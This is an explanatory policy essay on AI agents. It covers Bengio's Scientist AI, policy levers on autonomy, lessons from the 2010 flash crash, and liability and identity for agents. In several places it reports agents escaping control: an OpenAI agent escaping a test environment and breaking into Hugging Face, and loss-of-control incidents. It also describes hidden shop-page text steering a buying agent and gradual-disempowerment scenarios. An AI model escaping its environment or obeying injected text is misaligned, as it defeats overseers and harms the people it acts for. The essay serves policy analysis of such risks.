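Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build models that have no goals of their own. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. LawZero divides agency into what a system can affect, how far it pursues goals and how intelligent it is. It aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

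Bengio traces unwanted goals to the way companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate text written by people, who want things and sometimes lie to get them. Training then rewards it for giving answers that users approve of. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing both the data and the rewards.

Software would label nearly everything people write as a "communication act", a record that somebody said something. Only direct measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running programs would count as facts. If a blogger writes that a vitamin prevents colds, the model, called the Predictor, would learn that the blogger wrote it and estimate from the rest of the data whether it is true. It should likewise try to explain a sentence like "I don't want to die" rather than imitate it.

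The change to the rewards, called consequence invariance, is that nothing that results from the model's predictions may influence its training. If developers rewarded a model whenever its forecasts of bank failures came true, it could learn to make forecasts that cause a run on the bank. The Predictor could not earn a reward this way because it would learn only from a fixed set of data. A company would break the condition even by trying two versions of the model on its customers and keeping the more popular one.

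LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of how the system would handle a dangerous question. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that number, separate software uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would increase the risk of serious harm. The Predictor puts the chance of harm at 30%, so the software withholds the answer.

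Under stated assumptions, Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among possible Predictors that perform about equally well in training. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the most by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if one in a billion were dangerous and training raised the share at most a thousandfold, the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that the real values are small because a disaster would require many wrong answers that all favour the same harmful plan, and nothing in the training rewards that. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

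In late 2026, Scientist AI was still mostly a design. The paper specifies what the labelling software must do but does not supply that software. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Money has become less of an obstacle since LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. The whole sum is only a few per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter.

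LawZero's first product would be a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' AI systems and blocks those it rates as too risky. The guardrail could make agents safer but would not replace them. If it worked well, firms might trust agents with more decisions, and agents would probably spread faster.

### Would people pay for AI that leaves them in charge?

Safer designs also need buyers. Drago thinks automation will create them, because people whose jobs are at risk will pay for AI that helps them stay competitive. He expects these products to improve quickly, since workers far outnumber employers and companies that sell to the public tend to update their products faster. He thinks the opportunity may not last, because people who have already lost their income to automation cannot pay for much. He therefore wants engineers and investors to start now.

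Drago acknowledges that having more customers is different from having richer ones. A million workers paying £20 a month spend £240 million a year, while employers who replace 10,000 workers at £40,000 each save £400 million. Workers may also have no say in whether they are replaced. A translator can buy excellent software, but the agency still decides whether to employ her. Drago doesn't guarantee that his approach will work, and his company, Workshop Labs, builds the kind of AI he recommends.

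The product he describes would also do more than give advice. Workshop Labs is developing models that are each aligned to one person's values and trained on that person's data. He imagines billions of them completing tasks and trading information for their owners. This would change who controls and profits from agents, but it would put many more of them into use.

Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2024, would rather have AI that advises people than AI that acts for them. In a column in the Gulf Times, he warns that autonomous agents would automate more jobs and deprive people of the chance to learn by making decisions. He also expects agents to make bargaining harsher.

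Suppose a supplier can make a part for £60 and a manufacturer would pay up to £100. Both gain from any price in between, and people usually compromise because they care about their reputation or lack the nerve to hold out. If the manufacturer uses an agent trained never to pay more than £62, a supplier with no other customers may have to accept. But if the supplier then gets an agent that refuses anything below £98, there is no deal, and the companies lose the £40 they could have shared.

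The argument depends on firms continuing to use such stubborn agents after losing deals. A manufacturer that ran short of parts could raise its agent's limit to £75. A manager who always followed an adviser's uncompromising recommendations would do just as much damage as an agent, but she would have a chance to change her mind before the talks collapsed. In his column, Acemoglu does not propose a tax or law to bring about the kind of AI he prefers.

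### How an adviser becomes an agent

The main objection to all these proposals is that a capable adviser may not remain one. A programmer can turn a language model into a simple agent with a loop:

```
record = goal + list of tools
repeat:
    action = model(record)
    if action is "finished": stop
    result = run(action)
    record = record + action + result
```

The grocery agent went through this cycle. A basic version can take fewer than a hundred lines of code, not counting the tools, and free programs such as OpenClaw provide one ready-made. The model itself does not change. To require a person's approval, the programmer adds a step before `run(action)`, and anyone who controls the code can delete that step.

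Even a system that only estimates probabilities can direct an agent. Someone who wants to win a building contract could write a program that lists ten possible next steps, uses the Predictor to find the one most likely to succeed, carries it out and repeats. The goal would be in that program, and the Predictor would still have no goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues accept this. Their proof concerns goals that arise inside the Predictor and does not rule out its use in an agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a direction of the organisation's current research.

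Such an agent might not be very good. With ten options at each step, planning six steps ahead means comparing a million sequences, unless another model narrows these to the few worth considering. Mistakes also accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task without an error only 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). At 99.5% per step, it does so 90% of the time. Developers improve these odds partly by training models on long tasks, so leaving out that training would be an obstacle. The obstacle would shrink as models improved in general, and anyone with the weights could add the training later.

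A developer that keeps the model on its own servers has more ways to prevent the conversion. It can refuse to produce commands for tools, limit the number of requests, or look for accounts that report a result and ask for the next step every few seconds. A customer might disguise a few tasks but could hardly disguise a million a day. None of these methods works on a downloaded model. Scientist AI's guardrail is also separate code, so a user with a copy of the Predictor could leave it out. To prevent misuse, LawZero would probably have to keep the Predictor on servers run by people it trusts.

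The objection is therefore convincing against a policy that relies only on model design. It is weaker against rules on how organisations use models, since a hospital that turned its diagnostic adviser into an agent that prescribes drugs would risk its licence. Even if people build agents around a model, keeping goals out of the model itself helps inspectors, who can read an agent's goals in the outside program much more easily than they can find goals hidden in a model's parameters.

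### How a policy could change a firm's choice

Suppose a company that manages rented flats uses an AI assistant to help handle repair requests. Each request costs the company £4, of which 50p pays for the software's recommendation and £3.50 for an employee to make the decision. An agent that approves or refuses repairs by itself costs £1 per request. But suppose the agent wrongly refuses two more urgent repairs per 1,000 requests than the employees do, and each of these mistakes costs a tenant £2,500 in hotel bills and ruined belongings. The agent then saves the company £3 per request and costs tenants an average of £5.

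| Policy | Company's cost with the assistant | Company's cost with the agent | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £4 | £1 | Agent |
| Tax of £1 on each decision an agent makes alone | £4 | £2 | Agent |
| Liability, if every tenant harmed by the extra mistakes gets full compensation | £4 | £6 | Assistant |
| Liability, if half of them do | £4 | £3.50 | Agent |
| Certification that lets the agent approve repairs but not refuse them | £4 | £1.35 | Agent, with employees deciding refusals |

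Liability is well targeted because it charges the company for harm rather than for autonomy. If a later agent made no more mistakes than the employees, the company could switch to it without penalty. But in this example, liability changes the company's choice only if more than 60% of the harmed tenants get compensation. Many tenants may not know that an agent refused their repair, or may not have time to claim.

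A tax would have to exceed £3 per decision, and would then discourage harmless agents too. The company might also avoid it by paying someone to click "yes" hundreds of times an hour. Governments could instead cut taxes on labour. In 2020 Acemoglu and two other economists estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and software and equipment at about 5%. If taxes make up a quarter of the employee's £3.50, removing them would save 88p per request. That is too little to change this company's choice, but it could matter where the two options cost nearly the same.

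The certification rule costs the company much less than going back to the assistant. If the agent recommends refusing 10% of requests, an employee decides only those, which adds an average of 35p per request. If employees catch half of the agent's extra mistakes, the average harm to tenants falls from £5 to £2.50. The combined cost to the company and its tenants is then £3.85, slightly less than with the assistant and far less than the £6 with an unrestricted agent.

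Procurement conditions influence suppliers that don't want to lose a customer. Suppose a council's flats account for 20,000 of the requests, and the council hires only companies whose employees decide every repair. The company could use the assistant for the council and the agent for everyone else, which would still save it £90,000 a year. It would use the assistant everywhere only if the extra cost of running both systems exceeded that saving. A government can set such conditions for its own contracts without regulating the whole market, but their effect on other customers depends on how hard it is for suppliers to run both systems.

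### Did firms restrict agents after the 2026 incidents?

Firms might also limit agents without government policy if they came to fear them, and events in 2026 gave them some reason to. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In November, California sued OpenAI because of 80 loss-of-control incidents, according to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026).

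Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reported in September that companies were restricting what agents could do and which systems they could reach. A manager at the security company TrendAI described the choice between one agent with access to everything and several specialised agents, whose mistakes would do less damage. The head of the engineering company QBurst thought most businesses should use cheaper, less capable models for now.

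The article also cites a survey of 500 companies by Infosys and HfS Research. Nearly 60% said that their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. But the survey came out earlier in 2026, so it is evidence that firms were already cautious, not that they reacted to the break-in.

Other evidence points towards more autonomy. Claude Code now uses automated review by default instead of asking the user for approval. Two months after the break-in, OpenAI was turning away new subscribers to one of its plans. *Superintelligence and Law* (March 2026) had already concluded that the prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe "has not borne out".

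These findings are compatible because a firm can give its agents narrower access while running more of them. The interviews suggest that some buyers responded to the risk this way, but there is little sign that they went back to assistants.

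## Should institutions be designed before agents are widespread?

People usually argue for designing institutions early because national arrangements are hard to change later. A firm that gives its agents too much access can restrict it within a week, but a country may need years to change how agents identify themselves or who pays when they do damage. The change gets harder once thousands of companies have built their systems around a different arrangement. The usual reason for waiting is that nobody knows what the agents of 2030 will be like.

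### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but people can't yet tell what needs changing. By the time its harms are obvious, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem.

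In 2025, researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, made a similar argument about agents. They warned that early opportunities to make a technology safe can pass very quickly, and that adding safeguards once it is widely used is often costly.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options they could cheaply reverse, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Suppose a payment network could add a way for agents to identify themselves for $2 million today, with a 50% chance that the design proves wrong and costs another $2 million to replace. Acting now would then cost $3 million on average. If the network waits, it will know what it needs, but changing the systems of every connected shop will cost $10 million. Even ignoring any harm in the meantime, waiting is cheaper on average only if the chance that the network will ever need the feature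 is below 30%. If the first design costs only $1 million to replace, that threshold falls to 25%.

### Markets without legal identities

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, thinks agents are entering markets that are not ready for them. In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024), she points out that people have to show identification to get a job and new companies have to register a name, an address and someone customers can sue, but an agent can start trading without doing either.

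Economists tend to take for granted the legal institutions that trade depends on. Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that voluntary trade presupposes property, contract and agency law, and that even a private credit-rating agency needs legal identities to attach its ratings to. Ancient Athens, for example, let only registered citizens own land and enforce contracts in court.

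This history only partly supports designing institutions in advance. By Hadfield and Koh's own account, legal identity emerged as trade and cities grew and people could no longer rely on knowing one another, so markets opened before the institution was complete. But those societies had centuries to adjust, whereas a software company can sell an agent to millions of people within months.

### Gradual disempowerment

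*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a more alarming reason to act early. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need human work. This need may matter even more than the deliberate influence of voters and consumers, and it is easy to overlook because it has never gone away.

For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people earn wages and spend them. Governments need taxpayers, and they also need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI agents did most of the work people do now, a government could live on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-funded states, which often depend less on their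 citizens' consent.

They expect the changes to reinforce one another. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend some of the money lobbying for laws that let it replace more. This could happen without any AI system planning a takeover, even while the economy grows quickly. People might end up living comfortably but deciding very little or, worse, AI systems might outbid them for land and energy. Either outcome could be permanent, because people would have lost the income and bargaining power they would need to reverse it.

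Pensioners complicate this argument because most do no paid work, yet democratic governments often treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire one day. Norway complicates the comparison with oil states, since it has remained a strong democracy. But it was already a democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, so it also suggests that good institutions are worth having before the money arrives.

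Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that make the problem worse and none that would hold it back, as though people would watch their influence disappear without organising or fighting over it. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that people would rely on to stop them. That is possible, but they don't estimate how strong this effect would be compared with the opposition.

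The argument is most useful as a warning about timing. A government that waits for a crisis before acting may never see one, because a gradual loss of influence has no obvious starting point.

### How early rules can go wrong

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, written for heavy steam engines, required someone to walk ahead of the vehicle. The law also applied to the first motor cars until Parliament exempted them in 1896. Something similar happened with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, so legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models.

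Agents could make such mistakes more likely because they differ from the people for whom existing institutions evolved. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) argues that every theory of how agents should organise economically draws on one observed case, humans. Suppose an agent that owes money copies itself. A law that treated agents like human traders would not settle whether the copy shares the debt, counts as a new business or is merely a tool of the original.

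Lawmakers can reduce the damage by giving a rule an expiry date and requiring evidence before they renew it. They can also specify a result, such as being able to find whoever runs an agent, and leave the technical method open. Both approaches have drawbacks. Firms may be reluctant to spend money complying with a rule that could expire in a year, and every renewal gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule.

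Existing companies may also shape early rules to keep out competitors. If certifying an agent costs $1 million, a developer that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing can easily pay, but a start-up with $2 million in the bank may have to close. Delaying the rules may not help, because the leading companies could be richer and harder to regulate by then. A better answer is to keep basic duties such as registration cheap and reserve expensive tests for the most capable agents.

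Some critics also worry that preparing for agents will help them spread. Firms that expect their rivals to have agents may buy them early, a self-fulfilling prophecy of the kind Jedlička describes. A government that sets up registries and courts for agents could strengthen that expectation, and would also make agents safer to buy. At a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, an international group of AI researchers, officials and companies identified worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to adoption, so removing those worries would probably speed it up.

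The objection is persuasive against measures that mainly make agents more convenient, such as a standard contract that lets them buy from one another. It is weaker against liability, which makes careless use more expensive, and against a registry, which officials would also need to enforce a ban. Expectations can also work against the technology, as Jedlička thinks the prospect of advanced AI could provoke serious opposition before it arrives.

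However, a parliament that spends a year on rules for contracts between agents has less time to consider whether to restrict the agents themselves. One can still argue for both, as SIPRI's researchers do when they call for international rules on how agents interact and also insist that large-scale deployment is "not inevitable, but a choice".

### The flash crash of May 2010

Financial markets are a test of early and late rules, because automated trading spread before regulators had adapted to it. By 2010, high-frequency trading made up an estimated half or more of US share trading. The programs were much narrower than today's AI agents but, like them, acted faster than people could approve their actions.

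At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so its target rose as other programs traded more.

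The contract's price fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of such pauses. They found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by rushing to trade ahead of slower investors.

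There was no common pause in trading for individual shares, and some kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points and the market briefly lost $1 trillion. SIPRI's essay gives this loss as the cost of the crash, which is misleading because prices regained much of it that afternoon.

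The American authorities reacted quickly. Their staffs published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The rule was a trial that would expire in December unless renewed (SEC, 2010). The exchanges and the industry's own regulator had proposed it. Their involvement probably helped it pass quickly, but such involvement also makes people worry about regulatory capture.

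Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but the SEC later acknowledged that the process for choosing them had not been clear or transparent. New standards gave the exchanges less discretion.

### Knight Capital

The SEC was already working on another problem, which was that some brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. It proposed its market access rule in January 2010, nearly four months before the flash crash (Cadwalader, *The SEC Publishes Final Rule Regulating Access to Securities Markets*), and adopted it in November (SEC, 2010). The rule required brokers to have automatic checks that block apparently mistaken orders, and orders above preset financial limits, before they reach an exchange. Firms had until July 2011 to comply.

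A year later the trading firm Knight Capital broke the rule. In late July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly, which reactivated an old, defective function. When the market opened on 1 August, the system did not register when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. It sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

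The SEC (2013) found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving its system with those coming in. Before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under the market access rule.

Rules adopted after the flash crash seem to have limited the damage to everyone else. In a statement summarised by the law firm CMS (2012), the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, credited the trading pauses for individual shares and the clearer standards for cancelling trades. City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 shares but cancelled trades in only six. Schapiro was defending her own agency's rules, but a comparison with the confused cancellations of 2010 supports her view.

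| Rule or safeguard | When it arrived | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Halts for the whole market | 1988 | Did not trigger in the flash crash |
| Chicago exchange's automatic pause | Before the flash crash | Stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, after which prices recovered |
| Market access rule | Proposed before the flash crash; binding a year before Knight's loss | Did not prevent the loss, because Knight did not comply |
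| Pauses for individual shares | Five weeks after the flash crash | Halted some shares during Knight's malfunction |
| Clearer standards for cancelling trades | Months after the flash crash | Guided the exchanges after Knight's malfunction |
| Price bands and lower thresholds for market-wide halts | Approved in May 2012, in use from 2013 | Came too late for Knight |

Regulators introduced the price bands to improve on the pauses. A pause begins after prices have moved, and a mistaken trade can trigger one. Nazareth (2012), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*, explains that the new rule would prevent such trades. For most large companies, it blocked trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market from falls of 10%, 20% and 30% to 7%, 13% and 20%. The old halts had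 triggered only once in 24 years, while the new ones stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread.

Regulators approved the price bands for a one-year trial, repeatedly amended the details, and made them permanent only in 2019. The expiry date therefore kept the rule open to revision but did not force a quick final decision.

Repair was quick mainly because of arrangements that predated both failures. Every order reached the market through a broker who was legally responsible for it. Exchanges could stop trading and cancel trades, and their records let investigators connect trades to accounts, second by second. The SEC had authority over the stock exchanges and brokers. Nobody had designed these arrangements for high-speed programs, but they let officials write specific rules within weeks of learning what had gone wrong.

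The history therefore supports building general abilities early, such as identifying participants and stopping them, and writing many of the detailed rules later. Knight's loss also shows the danger of relying on an early rule without checking that firms follow it.

### When repair afterwards is not enough

Exchanges could cancel a bad trade, but some mistakes cannot be undone. SIPRI describes a hypothetical laboratory run by agents that fail to coordinate their safety procedures and accidentally release a dangerous pathogen. A clear rule adopted five weeks later would not reverse the release. Strict limits make sense in such a laboratory before the first accident, even if some prove unnecessary.

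Repair also requires someone who can stop the system. Trading passed through a few exchanges, but agents running on downloaded models may use rented servers in a dozen countries. If their owners are unknown, officials may not know whom to ask for the records.

A company whose agents cause an accident may also be unable to cover the losses. Knight Capital bore most of its own loss and needed a $400 million rescue within days. A small company running the same number of agents might have gone bankrupt and left its customers to pay. Compulsory insurance could prevent this, but only if the company bought it before the accident.

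Slow harms are harder to recognize than sudden ones like the flash crash, which was visible on every trading screen within minutes. If agents gradually took over the work that gives people bargaining power, each step might look like an ordinary business decision. Governments would have to decide in advance which warning signs to watch for, such as a fall in the share of national income that goes to workers, and how to respond to them. Otherwise they could keep arguing about whether the problem was real until it was difficult to reverse.

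### Steps that make sense under either view

Some measures are worth taking whether or not anyone can slow the spread of agents.

| Step | Use if the spread can be slowed | Use if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what agents do and how often they fail | Check whether limits are working | Decide where defences are most urgent |
| Register the most powerful models with governments | Know which developers a limit must cover | Get earlier warning of new abilities |
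| Keep records of agents' actions and report serious incidents | Find the uses that need restricting | Trace faults and repair them |
| Test different companies' agents together | Delay combinations that prove unsafe | Fix problems before the agents meet in use |
| Build ways to pause agents and reverse transactions | Enforce a restriction | Limit the damage from a failure |

Measurement is the most direct answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because it reduces the ignorance that makes early rules unreliable. Hadfield proposes registering the most powerful models before registering agents, because only the companies now know how close they are to releasing more autonomous systems. SIPRI's researchers recommend neutral environments for testing agents from different developers together, because no existing framework requires companies to do so.

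A workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also favoured better measurement, along with technical safeguards and a review of existing law. Its report accepts that nobody knows how agents will develop, and warns that making them easier to monitor can conflict with privacy. A complete record of a shopping agent's actions, for example, could reveal its owner's medicines and debts, so a government that requires records should also limit who may read them and for how long.

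The group that met in Singapore in 2026 supports work on institutions now. In July it published a consensus on research priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The group made society's resilience a separate priority because efforts to prevent harm had gaps. It calls for technical systems that identify agents and detect harmful behaviour, and for institutions that penalise it. Its proposals include new market mechanisms, ways for agents to build reputations and settle disputes, and bodies that give guidance on how AI should behave.

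The contributors found the most agreement on identifying agents, while work on detecting and repairing harm was much less mature. They doubted that all companies would follow common standards and were unsure whether existing institutions could adapt fast enough. The document sets research priorities rather than recommending laws, and its contributors did not all agree on how to rank those priorities. It is good evidence that experts want these institutions studied, but it doesn't show that any particular design works.

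Governments have more reason to wait before taking steps that are hard to undo and would help only if agents become common, such as passing a law that lets agents own property. If that law turned out to be a mistake, the government would have to decide what to do with everything the agents had bought.

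## How can someone be made to answer for what an agent does?

No legal system yet treats an AI agent as someone who can own property or pay damages. When an agent does harm, a court has to find a person or company behind it, establish what happened and collect the damages. Any of these steps can fail. The agent may have used a borrowed login, its log may be missing, or the firm that ran it may be bankrupt.

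### Infrastructure outside the agent

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use *agent infrastructure* to mean shared technical systems, outside the agents, that shape how agents deal with the world. They compare these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which affect all drivers, including those who learned badly. Training a model to follow instructions is more like a driving course, which improves one driver.

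Agent infrastructure has three functions:

- **Attribution** connects an action to a particular agent and to the person or company behind it. Thousands of people may use the same model at once, so an identifier has to belong to an *instance*, which is one copy working for one user with its own tools and history.
- **Interaction** systems shape how agents deal with others. A website could give agents a separate entrance and close it if a malicious message began spreading between them, while human customers carried on shopping. An escrow service could hold a buyer's money until the seller delivers.
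- **Response** systems detect harm and repair it, through incident reports and ways to undo an agent's actions. Reports from the people an agent deals with are especially useful when it runs on its owner's computer, because no company can monitor it there.

Some of these systems help a single firm immediately. A bank that can reverse its own agent's transfers benefits even if no other bank can. But an identifier is useless until shops and other agents can read it, so somebody has to persuade many organisations to adopt the same one.

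### One disputed purchase

Suppose Priya asks her agent to buy a washing machine for up to £500, and it orders one for £1,900 with her card. She wants her money back, but the shop insists that the order was valid.

A shop may not know that an agent placed an order. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the American standards agency, explains that people often give agents the passwords they use themselves, which makes an agent hard to distinguish from its user. NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to whoever operates it. The work on this for consumer agents is at an early stage. Employers can do it with existing standards, but many don't. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

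Priya also needs proof that she authorised £500 and no more. OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with Google" buttons, lets a person give software limited access without handing over a password. A newer extension can describe permissions in finer detail. This works reasonably well for one agent. If Priya's agent passes the payment to a second agent, which passes it to a third, each should receive no more authority than the one before it. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking such a chain.

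Deciding who should pay also requires a record of what happened. Priya may have typed £5,000 by mistake, or the agent may have misread the price. The shop's page might even have contained hidden text telling agents to choose the most expensive model. Each explanation suggests that a different person should pay. Kotz's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* summarises comments in which two industry coalitions asked for records that clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did. In Priya's case, the agent's developer may hold the only full log, which could show that the developer was at fault.

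Reversing the purchase is easier, because ways to undo bad purchases existed long before agents did. Banks can reverse card payments, and American law lets consumers dispute fraudulent ones. But Priya gave the agent her card, so her bank may not treat this as fraud. In Britain, her best protection is probably a consumer rule that lets her cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery. She would get the £1,900 back but might pay £60 to return the machine. Chan and colleagues warn that easy reversals can make users and developers careless, because somebody else bears the cost of their mistakes.

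If she misses the deadline, Priya has to sue the shop or the developer.

| Part of the dispute | What it would settle | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Whether an agent placed the order, and for whom | Usable standards within companies; early work for consumers |
| Delegated authority | Whether the agent was allowed to spend £1,900 | Good tools for one agent; no deployed standard for chains of agents |
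| Record | What went wrong | Logs in individual products; no standard covers the whole chain |
| Reversal | Whether Priya gets her money back | Card disputes and consumer cancellation rights; little for other kinds of action |
| Claim | Who pays any remaining loss | Ordinary courts applying general law |

NIST is trying to fill some of these gaps. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to strengthen America's role in international standards bodies, support open-source protocols and advance research on the security and identity of agents. Its concept paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task.

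The paper drew more than 600 responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026), on a related NIST consultation, describes a large group of companies that want agents to have unique credentials that can be revoked at machine speed. Several of those companies, such as Okta, sell identity products and would profit from such a rule. NIST published a second post, on design principles, in late October (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*), but the listing for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still described NIST's demonstration project as planned.

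None of this obliges anyone to identify an agent. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary too. It advises organisations that train or test highly capable agents to keep evidence after an incident, contact the people affected and notify the government. Companies have started selling their own systems for identifying agents. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports on one that Nvidia released in September. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa says that American government agencies have no unified system for identifying their own agents.

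### Does an agent's order bind its user?

Contract law has covered automated buying for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviews them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that courts will treat an AI agent as its deployer's instrument, so an order within the agent's scope would bind the deployer. Companies also cannot easily escape liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a fare.

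Priya's agent exceeded its scope, which makes her case harder. Under agency law, she would have to pay the shop for a human assistant's overspending if her conduct had given the shop good reason to think the assistant had permission. She could then try to recover the money from the assistant, but her AI agent has no money and owes her no legal duty. If the shop had received a signed spending limit of £500, it could hardly claim to have believed her budget was £1,900.

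In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law to show what can go wrong when someone delegates work. The agent may know things its principal doesn't, have wide discretion and fail to act loyally. People usually deal with this by rewarding good work, monitoring the agent and punishing disloyalty. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions people cannot easily interpret. The main limit of agency law is that it describes the duties a good agent should have, but someone other than the AI agent has to owe them.

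### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses holding developers responsible through this doctrine and through unjust enrichment, which can make a company give up profits it unfairly made at other people's expense. It notes that no established doctrine covers failures by autonomous agents. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developer, which suggests that American courts may treat at least some AI systems as products.

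European law is clearer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and some lost data but not purely financial losses, so it would not help Priya. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault caused harm, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

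Product liability is hard to apply to agents mainly because an agent is unfinished when it leaves the developer. The deployer writes its instructions and chooses its tools, so an agent may work well in a thousand offices and fail in one that connected it to the wrong database. It is also hard to say whether one bad order in 10,000 is a defect or the normal performance of a useful product.

Strict liability for deployers avoids much of this dispute, because a victim only has to show that the deployer's agent caused the harm. The deployer also decides how many agents to run and what they may do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) object in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability would discourage people from using agents unless they had practical ways to manage and insure against the risk. They propose a registry and automated legal checks of their own design, so they have an interest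 in this conclusion. The objection is strongest for consumers like Priya, who count as deployers but cannot inspect the product they use.

Ordinary negligence law may already cover more than companies expect. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, and that a deployer therefore can't escape responsibility by saying nobody could have predicted the exact mistake. California's lawsuit against OpenAI will test whether the company's safeguards were adequate, although it mainly concerns how OpenAI developed and tested its models. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework designed for autonomous agents.

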